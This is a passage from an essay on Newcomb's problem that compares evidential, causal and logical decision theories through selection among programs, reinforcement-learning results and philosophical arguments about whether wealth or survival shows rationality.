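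Neal reaches both answers by causal reasoning. If a simulation would be conscious in the same way as the person, a participant can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If she gives the two possibilities even odds and cares about the money the original takes home, one-boxing is worth 500,000 for its effect on the box, and taking the second box is worth 500. A causal program that reasons this way survives alongside the one-boxers when the predictor runs its code. Neal shows that choosing at random may be best if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations.

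### When an action is only a symptom

When the predictor relies on a marker, Newcomb's problem is close to a medical one. *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, a forum post, describes a predictor who looks only at the chooser's DNA and runs no simulation. People who take both boxes usually have a certain gene, and she leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who has it. If lung cancer replaces the empty box and the pleasure of smoking replaces the extra 1,000, this becomes the smoking problem from the opening section.

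The evidential reasoner treats the two alike. Altair derives its rule from a similar case, in which a parasite makes people fond of cats and may also make them ill. The reasoner allows itself a small pleasure s only if

s/B > P(ill | pleasure) − P(ill | no pleasure),

where B is the harm from the illness. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth 1,000 and escaping cancer 1,000,000. The evidential reasoner therefore abstains whenever smokers' risk of cancer is more than 0.001 higher than everyone else's, and gives up 1,000 for nothing.

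How much this error matters depends on how often each problem comes up. Let w be the share of encounters that are Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who reads code at an accuracy of 0.9, and let the rest be smoking cases. Assume that the lesion behind the cancer strikes all types of program equally often. Health then adds the same amount to every type's average and drops out of the comparison. The evidential reasoner gains 799,000 on the causal reasoner in each Newcomb encounter and loses 1,000 in each smoking case, so it earns more overall when

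799,000w > 1,000(1 − w), that is, when w > 1/800.

The logical reasoner takes one box and smokes, so it avoids both losses. These are the average payoffs per encounter:

| Share of Newcomb encounters | Evidential | Causal | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 450 | 1,050 | 1,450 |
| 1 in 800 | 1,125 | 1,125 | 2,124 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 2,000 | 9,990 |

For a predictor with accuracy a, the evidential reasoner's break-even share is 0.001/(2a − 1), which is 1 in 200 when the predictor is right 60% of the time and 1 in 20 at 51%. The logical reasoner never earns less than the others, and it earns more than the evidential reasoner wherever smoking cases occur. This mixture therefore separates two theories that earn the same in a population playing only Newcomb's problem.

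The logical reasoner's perfect results depend on its knowing which kind of problem it faces. If it mistakes a gene test for a code reader, it takes one box and gives up 1,000, as the evidential reasoner does. If it mistakes a code reader for a gene test, it takes both boxes and loses 799,000 on average, so taking one box risks the smaller loss when it is unsure.

### Can introspection remove the correlation?

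Evidential theorists answer the smoking case with the tickle defense, which Yudkowsky and Soares trace to Ellery Eells (1984). The lesion works by giving people a craving, and someone deciding whether to smoke can notice whether she feels it. Suppose 60% of people with the craving have the lesion. If she feels the craving, her chance of having the lesion is 60% whether or not she smokes. Her act adds no information about the lesion, so the evidential reasoner smokes too.

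Critics have used models of deliberation as a process over time to argue that the defense fails. Huttegger replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that an adequate account of rational deliberation includes processes in which introspection breaks the correlation, though he calls his proposal modest.

The defense can remove the evidential reasoner's advantage under selection. If introspection also removes the correlation between choice and prediction, the evidential reasoner takes both boxes and earns the same as the causal reasoner. Introspection then saves it 1,000 in each smoking case but loses it 799,000 in each Newcomb encounter.

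Whether the defense reaches that far depends on what the chooser can learn about herself. Neal counts a case as Newcomb's problem only if the participant's knowledge, including of how her deliberation is going, barely changes the predictor's accuracy given her choice. On that definition, introspection can remove the problem in the smoking case but leave Newcomb's problem intact. A program facing a code reader can be in this position. It can inspect its cravings, but the predictor has already run it to completion, and until the program settles on a choice, that choice is still evidence about what is in the box. An evidential program of this kind would smoke and take one box, so selection could no longer separate it from the logical reasoner. The risk is that it predicts its own choice too soon and takes both boxes, as in the earlier cases of knowing too much.

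### Topper's simulation

Topper ran three games with the method described in the opening section. He left out the evidential reasoner because it has problems and is unpopular, so his runs compare the logical reasoner mainly with the causal one.

The first game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation earned each player 7 and mutual defection earned each 4, while a lone defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of causal reasoners, unconditional cooperators and logical reasoners. Before acting, each agent received a signal that identified its opponent's type with 90% accuracy. The logical reasoners cooperated only when the signal indicated another logical reasoner. In the first generation they averaged 6.8, compared with 6.1 for causal reasoners and 3.1 for cooperators, and over 750 generations they came to dominate the population.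 They also did so in further runs with random payoffs, and with signal accuracy as low as about 65%. At 60% and below, they always defected and did no better than causal reasoners.

Topper built part of this result into the setup. He assumed that two logical reasoners who receive the same signal always choose alike, and he gave them a signal for recognizing each other. The signal shows an agent's type and does not depend on what the agent is about to do, so it is a marker, and nobody in his population could fake it. With his payoffs, a mutant that sent the logical reasoners' signal and always defected would average 9.4 among logical reasoners, while they average 6.7 with each other. The mutant would spread until it made up about 44% of the population. At that point the signal would no longer justify cooperation, and everyone would defect and earn 4.

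Mutation also helped the logical reasoners get started. When causal reasoners began with a nine-to-one majority and Topper turned mutation off, the ratio barely changed. Selection gave the logical reasoners no advantage, presumably because they met each other too rarely for cooperation to be worthwhile. With mutation on, they eventually won, but their early growth came partly from random switching between types, which always adds to whichever type is rare.

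Topper's second game was the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which an agent who finds the large prize missing takes the small one. With prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that is 99% accurate, one-boxing averages 9,910 and two-boxing 1,100. In a population of 3,000, logical reasoners took over so quickly that the result after 200 generations was the same even when the population started with none of them. Topper then did six runs with randomly drawn prizes and accuracy, and logical reasoners quickly dominated in three. By his formulas, when the accuracy is too low for one-boxing to average more with the given prizes, logical reasoners also take both boxes, and the two types tie.

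This predictor responds to what the agent will do, so a faked signal can't fool her. That makes the result more robust than the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the result already follows from the two averages before any agent reproduces, so the simulation adds only the speed of the takeover.

In the third game, agents guess a number from 0 to 100 and earn more the closer they come to two thirds of the average guess. A third of the population guesses at random, and their guesses average 50. In the first round the causal reasoners guess 23.68 and the logical reasoners guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average. Over many generations the logical reasoners settle at about 78% of the population and the causal reasoners at 22%.

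The whole difference here comes from the design. Topper's causal reasoner leaves other causal reasoners out of its forecast of the average, on the grounds that its own guess is independent of theirs. Causal decision theory doesn't require this. A causal reasoner may predict what others will guess, including other causal reasoners, as long as it doesn't suppose that its own guess changes theirs. If both types include everyone in their forecasts, both guess 20, the target is 20, and they earn the same. Topper concedes that his causal reasoner is "perhaps rather shallow" and calls its method an approximation.

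### Learning as a second kind of selection

A single program can also change its behavior by repeating actions that have earned high payoffs. This selects among actions within one lifetime, much as evolution selects among programs across generations, but the two processes can favor different choices.

The simplest rule is to do whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar problems. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that a learner with this rule behaves as an evidential reasoner. Against a predictor who foresees each choice with 90% accuracy, the learner averages about 900,000 after taking one box and 101,000 after taking both, so it takes one box. These averages equal the expected values that evidential decision theory assigns to the two choices. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous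 Vehicles* (2016) tested standard learning algorithms on versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they likewise learned the action with the highest expected utility.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), get the opposite answer by changing what the predictor knows. Their learner has a policy, a probability for each action, and the predictor knows the policy but can't foresee which action the learner will draw from it. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the clear box holds 5. If the policy takes one box with probability x, the opaque box is full with probability x, and the actions earn on average:

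one box: 10x
both boxes: 10x + 5.

The learner estimates the value of each action, usually takes the one with the higher estimate, and occasionally tries the other. Suppose it now takes one box 90% of the time. Taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 14, so it shifts toward taking both. When x, the probability that it takes one box, has fallen to 10%, the averages are 1 and 6, and taking both still looks better by 5. But the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5x on average, so following these estimates lowers the learner's earnings from 9.5 to 5.5, and eventually to 5.

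A learner that occasionally tries taking both boxes does well for the same reason as a two-boxing mutant with the family header. The predictor filled the box based on a general tendency and doesn't notice a single departure from it. Bell and colleagues point out that if she instead predicts each act with fixed accuracy, including the trials, the problem becomes an ordinary one for learning algorithms. Oesterheld's learner takes one box in that case.

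They prove that if a learner of this kind keeps trying every action, ends up with accurate estimates, and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available given the policy. Ratifiability is Jeffrey's requirement for rational choice. In their Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable only if it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, so a learner that settles in the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy settles on defection. A learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, which any policy of always taking the same action satisfies, so it may get stuck on one-boxing and keep receiving a payoff of 10.

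In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether a traveler will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. But a learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimated value can't mix evenly, so its policy never settles.

Bell and colleagues think such situations are common once others know how a system behaves. For example, a self-driving car that alternates randomly between careful and aggressive days may learn that careful driving works better. But if all cars of that type then drive carefully and people know it, people may cut in front of them more often, an effect that the daily trials could not reveal.

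One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements an agent for small Newcomb-like problems that plans against the worst case its beliefs allow. Selection among programs already works on whole policies, because each program reproduces according to what its policy earns. If a population facing this predictor contained both kinds of learner, those that had found the best policy would average 10, and those that had followed the values of single actions would average 5. The learners averaging 5 would die out, although they had correctly learned that taking both boxes always yields 5 more.

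## What survival shows about rational choice

The last section ended with learners that died out even though what they had learned was true. Whether this counts against their reasoning depends on which kind of reasoning selection tends to produce and, separately, on whether survival is evidence of rationality. Causal decision theorists can accept every payoff table so far and still hold that one-boxers choose badly.

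### What changes when a program mutates

One argument that selection produces causal reasoners starts from physics. The microscopic laws do not distinguish past from future, and a deterministic organism can only ever do one thing. But at larger scales, the world's statistics fit networks of causes whose arrows point forward in time. A disturbance from outside such a network changes only what comes later, which is how Pearl's "do" operator treats an act. In an environment too complex for fixed instincts, an organism does well if it imagines each possible response as such a disturbance, predicts the results and picks the response that works out best, even though the others never happen.

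This works when nothing in the environment anticipates the organism. With a predictor, the outcome depends on where the imagined change begins. The organism could reason causally, imagining that it reaches for one box now while the contents stay fixed. It could also imagine having been a one-boxer all along, in which case the predictor would have filled the box. This second approach is close to logical reasoning.

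A mutation changes a program's code, and anyone who later reads that code responds to the change. The mutation's effect on fitness therefore includes the predictor's response, so selection favors one-boxers over causal reasoners when the predictor reads their code.

This suggests a second answer, that selection produces agents who follow the policy they would have committed to at birth. Revenge is an example. Hurting a thief leaves the victim worse off and doesn't bring the goods back, but thieves avoid people who are known to take revenge. People who have been robbed don't calculate this. They get angry, and the anger makes them act as if they had committed to revenge in advance. The claim therefore describes how agents behave without assuming anything about how they think.

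However, birth is not quite the right moment for the commitment. When the predictor fills a program's box according to what its parent did, a commitment at birth comes too late to affect that box. Selection still favors one-boxing, because a program that one-boxes increases its offspring's earnings.

Selection also differs from logical reasoning in which programs count as linked. Suppose two lineages arose separately but run functionally identical programs that cannot read code. Members of one lineage always play members of the other. A logical reasoner might treat all the programs as one function and cooperate, so everyone earns 2. But a mutant in the first lineage that defects earns 3, because its mutation doesn't affect the second, whose members still cooperate. Its descendants also earn 3, so defection spreads through the first lineage. The same happens in the second, until everyone earns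 0.

As in the section on shared origins, cooperation can last if programs play against their relatives often enough, whether or not they reason about linked decisions.

### When the best policy is the best response to each signal

A third answer comes from Okasha, in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*. An animal is looking for food in an area with snakes and leopards. There is no predator half the time, a snake one third of the time and a leopard one sixth of the time. The numbers of offspring it can expect are:

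| | No predator | Snake | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

An alarm tells the animal whether a predator is present, but not which kind. An animal that ignores the alarm and stays put averages 5, and one that flees to avoid the worst outcome averages 5.67. When there is an alarm, the predator is a snake two thirds of the time, so climbing is worth 2.67 on average and fleeing 1.33. An animal that climbs at the alarm averages 6.33 overall.

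Okasha proves that a policy has the highest expected number of offspring if and only if it picks, for every signal, an action with the highest expected payoff given that signal. This is because a policy's total is a sum over signals, so a better response to any one of them raises the total.

The proof assumes that the animal's policy doesn't affect how often each state and signal occurs. This assumption fails when a predictor responds to the policy. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, seeing the million is a signal, and taking both boxes after seeing it yields 1,000 more than taking one. But a program with that policy seldom sees the million, so it ends up poorer than a program that would take one box. The theorem therefore supports choosing the best act case by case only where the policy doesn't affect which cases arise.

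Okasha adds that an animal can follow the best policy without having beliefs or calculating anything. A rule such as "climb when the alarm sounds" is enough. Selection may therefore produce behavior that fits a decision theory without producing agents that use the theory to reason.

The result also requires a large population whose members face independent risks. One animal's encounter with a snake is largely independent of another's, but a harsh winter affects them all at once. When risks are shared, selection penalizes strategies with variable payoffs, and animals that do not maximize expected offspring can do better.

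Newcomb's problem can involve a shared risk too. Suppose the predictor reads the one-boxers' common code once per generation, misjudges it 10% of the time and treats every copy alike. One-boxers still average 900,000, but in one generation out of ten they all get nothing. If offspring are proportional to winnings and any two-boxers remain, the one-boxers die out the first time this happens. The chance of this happening within ten generations is 65%. In the last section, selection favored one-boxing at this accuracy because the predictor misjudged individual programs, not every copy at once.

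### The argument from wealth

The normative question predates these models. One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2012) defend the reasoning behind this question in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*. They argue that causal decision theory commits people to two-boxing even though everyone can see in advance that one-boxing has the higher average return.

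Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded instead in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behavior and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the "riches were reserved for the irrational". He argued that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the million wasn't there when they chose.

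Lewis then asked whether one-boxers had to accept that moral as well. To test this, he imagined a predictor who changes sides and leaves the million only for people he expects to make the choice that evidential theory calls irrational. He announces this policy, and the choosers believe him. The story contradicts itself:

- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, one-boxers can expect the million, which makes one-boxing rational.
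- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, two-boxers can expect the million and the extra thousand, which makes two-boxing rational.
- If neither is irrational, he never leaves the million. Taking both boxes is then better by a thousand, so one-boxing is irrational after all.

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem is sure, when choosing, that the rational choice will leave her poorer, whereas a one-boxer can never be sure of this. One-boxers can therefore go on treating foreseeable wealth as a sign of rationality, and two-boxers can go on denying that it is one. Lewis called this a standoff. Bales (2018) also concludes in *Richness and rationality* that the argument ends in deadlock, and that a newer version by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden does not resolve it.

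Adding reproduction doesn't break it either, since someone who thinks the predictor rewards irrationality will say that she also breeds it.

### Equal opportunity

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, argues that wealth is evidence of rationality only when people have had the same opportunities. Suppose an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for anyone with blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes and takes one box, while Green has green eyes and takes both. Blue usually leaves with $1,000,000 and Green with $1,000, but Blue wastes $1,000 every time by not taking the other box. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they have the neural property she looks for.

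Selection affects these two cases differently if the scanned property is part of what makes people take one box. A two-boxing mutant can keep its blue eyes, just as it can keep the header in the last section, but scanning for such a property is like reading the code. Wells could reply that the mutant's opportunity was still fixed before it chose. That is true, so the comparison shows only that the two populations evolve differently.

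An argument against evidential decision theory needs a case in which all agents have equal opportunities. Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which evidential reasoners foreseeably do worse, but Ahmed and Price call it subtly incoherent, and Wells also finds it unsound. Wells's replacement starts with a fair coin that determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. A player can take the box for free, which is worth $1,000 on average, or pay $3,000 for it, which is worth −$2,000 on average, so nobody should pay.

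Wells then adds a predictor and a light. If the box contains the check and she expects the player to take it for free, she turns the light on. If it contains the invoice and she expects the player to pay, she turns it off. Otherwise she tosses a coin. If her predictions are perfect, the evidential values after seeing the light are:

| | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
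| Light off | −3,667 | −4,000 |

The evidential reasoner pays in both cases. With the light on, for example, paying is conclusive evidence that the box contains the check. Before looking, it wants to take the box for free but knows it will change its mind once it sees the light. If it can, it therefore spends $2,000 to avoid looking, then takes the box for free and averages −$1,000. The causal reasoner looks, takes the box for free and averages $1,000. A coin determined the contents for both of them, so Wells concludes that the difference in wealth reflects a difference in rationality.

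Lewis's proof doesn't rule this case out, because the predictor is not rewarding any particular choice. The result does depend on her accuracy. If she is less than about 97% accurate, the evidential reasoner no longer has enough reason to pay because of the light, and it earns as much as the causal reasoner.

Defenders of evidential theory can answer that the evidential reasoner loses because it can't commit in advance. If it could commit to looking and then taking the box for free, it would do so and average $1,000. Wells replies that the causal reasoner can't commit in advance either, so this can't explain why the evidential reasoner does worse. Even so, the criticism applies only to evidential reasoners that choose one act at a time. Those that choose a whole policy avoid the loss, as do logical reasoners.

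In a population that plays both games, survival does little to settle which reasoner is rational. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the evidential reasoner outearns the causal one as long as Newcomb's problem makes up more than about 1 in 490 encounters. Wells would say that those encounters shouldn't count, but their payoffs still affect which reasoner survives.

*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* criticizes the appeal to opportunity by comparing it to a well-known type of thought experiment about free will. In these cases, someone does something of her own accord, but a device would have made her do it if she had started to choose otherwise. Many philosophers say she had no opportunity to do anything else. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this cannot also excuse two-boxers on the grounds that they never had an opportunity to get the million.

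In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow offers causal theorists a way to judge choices by the wealth people create instead of the wealth they end up with. In one dialogue, Chloe, who takes both boxes, objects that Erica, who takes only one, "had more money in front of" her. By Gallow's measure, taking both boxes always does better by $1,000. But the number of offspring depends on the wealth people end up with, so a population can lose the members who create the most wealth.

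### Which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems reward bad reasoning. In their example, a predictor gives a fortune to anyone who follows a theory that recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and punishes everyone else. The theory's followers get rich, but that doesn't show that the theory is good. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's problem is like this. Its reward depends on the choice the predictor expects, however the agent reasons, so an agent only has to be predictable and take one box.

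Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the agents' own choices account for any difference in what the boxes contain. It is not fair by Wells's standard, which requires that all agents face boxes with the same contents.

The commitments a causal reasoner would accept support this distinction. Before the prediction, it would commit to taking one box. It would not commit to avoiding smoking, because that would not affect the lesion. A green-eyed causal reasoner would likewise refuse to commit to one-boxing for Wells's observer. So even by causal standards, being a one-boxer has value in Newcomb's problem but not in the others. Causal theorists can accept this and still take both boxes when they have made no commitment.

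The definition of fairness remains informal. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of a particular logical reasoner. That reasoner always loses, although the outcome depends only on what each player does. The game seems unfair to that reasoner, but they don't know how to define a fair equivalent in general.

Critics of the logical theory focus on the rare cases in which a good policy turns out badly. Yudkowsky and Soares give one themselves. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, but she wrongly predicts this for 0.09% of the people who would refuse. People who refuse therefore lose $900 on average, while people who pay lose $1,000, so the logical reasoner refuses. It refuses even after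 the blackmail letter arrives, when paying would save it $999,000. It would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

In his 2019 critique of functional decision theory, William MacAskill describes a case with higher stakes. You must take one of two boxes. Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb if a predictor expected you to take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She has left a note saying that she expected you to take Right, so she put the bomb in Left. You can see the bomb, and you will never meet a predictor again. Functional decision theory recommends Left, because people who take Left almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thinks it is obvious that you should pay the $100.

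Selection would favor people who take Left unless dying were as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. That comparison uses the average outcome for everyone with the policy. Nearly all of them found an empty box, but the money they saved doesn't help the person looking at the bomb.

MacAskill also objects that tiny differences can reverse the theory's recommendation. Suppose a physical trait causes people to take one box and also puts money in it. The trait works like the smoking lesion, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. If an agent instead looks at the trait and puts the money in, she seems to count as a predictor, and the theory presumably recommends taking one box. Selection doesn't reverse in this way, because in both cases the outcome depends on whether a mutant that takes both boxes keeps the trait.

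The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz presented another problem in a 2018 review of functional decision theory. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. His father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. Selection also favors having children, since lineages that refuse die out. Yet everyone in the surviving lineage is miserable. Fitness measures only offspring, so a procedure's survival is evidence of its value to its owner only when getting what the owner wants leads to offspring.

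Another objection is that logical reasoners are deluded about what they can control, since they act as though they could change the past or the output of a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the same objection applies to deterministic causal reasoners, because they choose by imagining several acts when only one is physically possible.

### Counting and deliberating

As the section on shared origins explained, Skyrms uses Jeffrey's formula to calculate fitness without recommending it for individual choice.

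A type can spread even though each of its members would have done better by acting differently. Suppose a population is half CooperateBots and half DefectBots, with an assortment of 0.5. Cooperators meet cooperators 75% of the time and average 1.25, while defectors meet them 25% of the time and average 0.75, so cooperation spreads. But a cooperator that had defected against the same opponents would have averaged 2.25. The averages 1.25 and 0.75 are for types that meet different opponents. Someone deciding how to act needs to compare 1.25 with 2.25, the averages for two acts against the same opponents, unless her choice also affects whom she meets or what they do.

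Skyrms holds that evolution sometimes supports rational choice and sometimes does not. An evidential theorist can object that this view assumes causal decision theory, since it holds the opponents fixed when comparing acts. The objection is fair, and it leads back to Lewis's standoff between causal and evidential theorists.

### Rational dispositions and rational acts

David Gauthier tried to close the gap between surviving and choosing well in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared straightforward maximizers, who always choose the act that is best for them, with constrained maximizers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate. Neither can read minds perfectly. Suppose constrained maximizers make up a share x of the population, recognize each other with probability p, and mistake a straightforward maximizer for one of their own with probability q. With the standard payoffs they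 earn 2xp − (1 − x)q on average, while straightforward maximizers earn 3xq. Constrained maximizers do better if

p/q > 1 + 1/(2x).

When constrained maximizers are half the population, they need to recognize each other more than twice as often as they are fooled, and when they are 10%, more than six times as often. Gauthier argued that if their disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it, including cooperating when defecting would benefit them more.

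Derek Parfit rejected that last step. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Parfit argues that the man is rational to take the drug, but that what he does under its influence is still irrational. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, which sets Parfit's counterarguments against Gauthier's position, adds a demon who scans people's brains and tortures everyone above a minimal level of rationality. It would be good to fall below that level, but this does not make it rational to think badly.

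A defender of Gauthier can dismiss the demon as unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because it punishes a way of thinking regardless of what anyone does. Constrained maximizers benefit because of how they act. Nuclear deterrence is harder to dismiss. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes how strategists in the 1950s accepted that using the weapons in a full-scale exchange would be suicidal, and hence irrational, but still saw value in the threat. Gauthier's principle covers the disposition to retaliate as well as constrained maximization, even though a disposition to retaliate helps only if the threat works. If the threat fails, retaliating has no further benefit, whereas a constrained maximizer who cooperates with another benefits in the same encounter.

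Many people who take one box seem to reason as Gauthier does. When Wolfgang Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, the one-boxers were rarely evidential theorists. Their argument was that being committed to one-boxing is valuable, and many agreed that the same argument supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent, even though evidential theory recommends taking both in that case.

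Causal theorists can accept what these students say about commitment. Evidence about survival bears directly on which program to submit, and they can make that choice on causal grounds, as shown earlier. That evidence does not show that the program has any reason to leave the thousand behind once it sees the million. Yudkowsky and Soares think the program does have a reason, because the predictor would have left the box empty for a program that reconsiders at that point.
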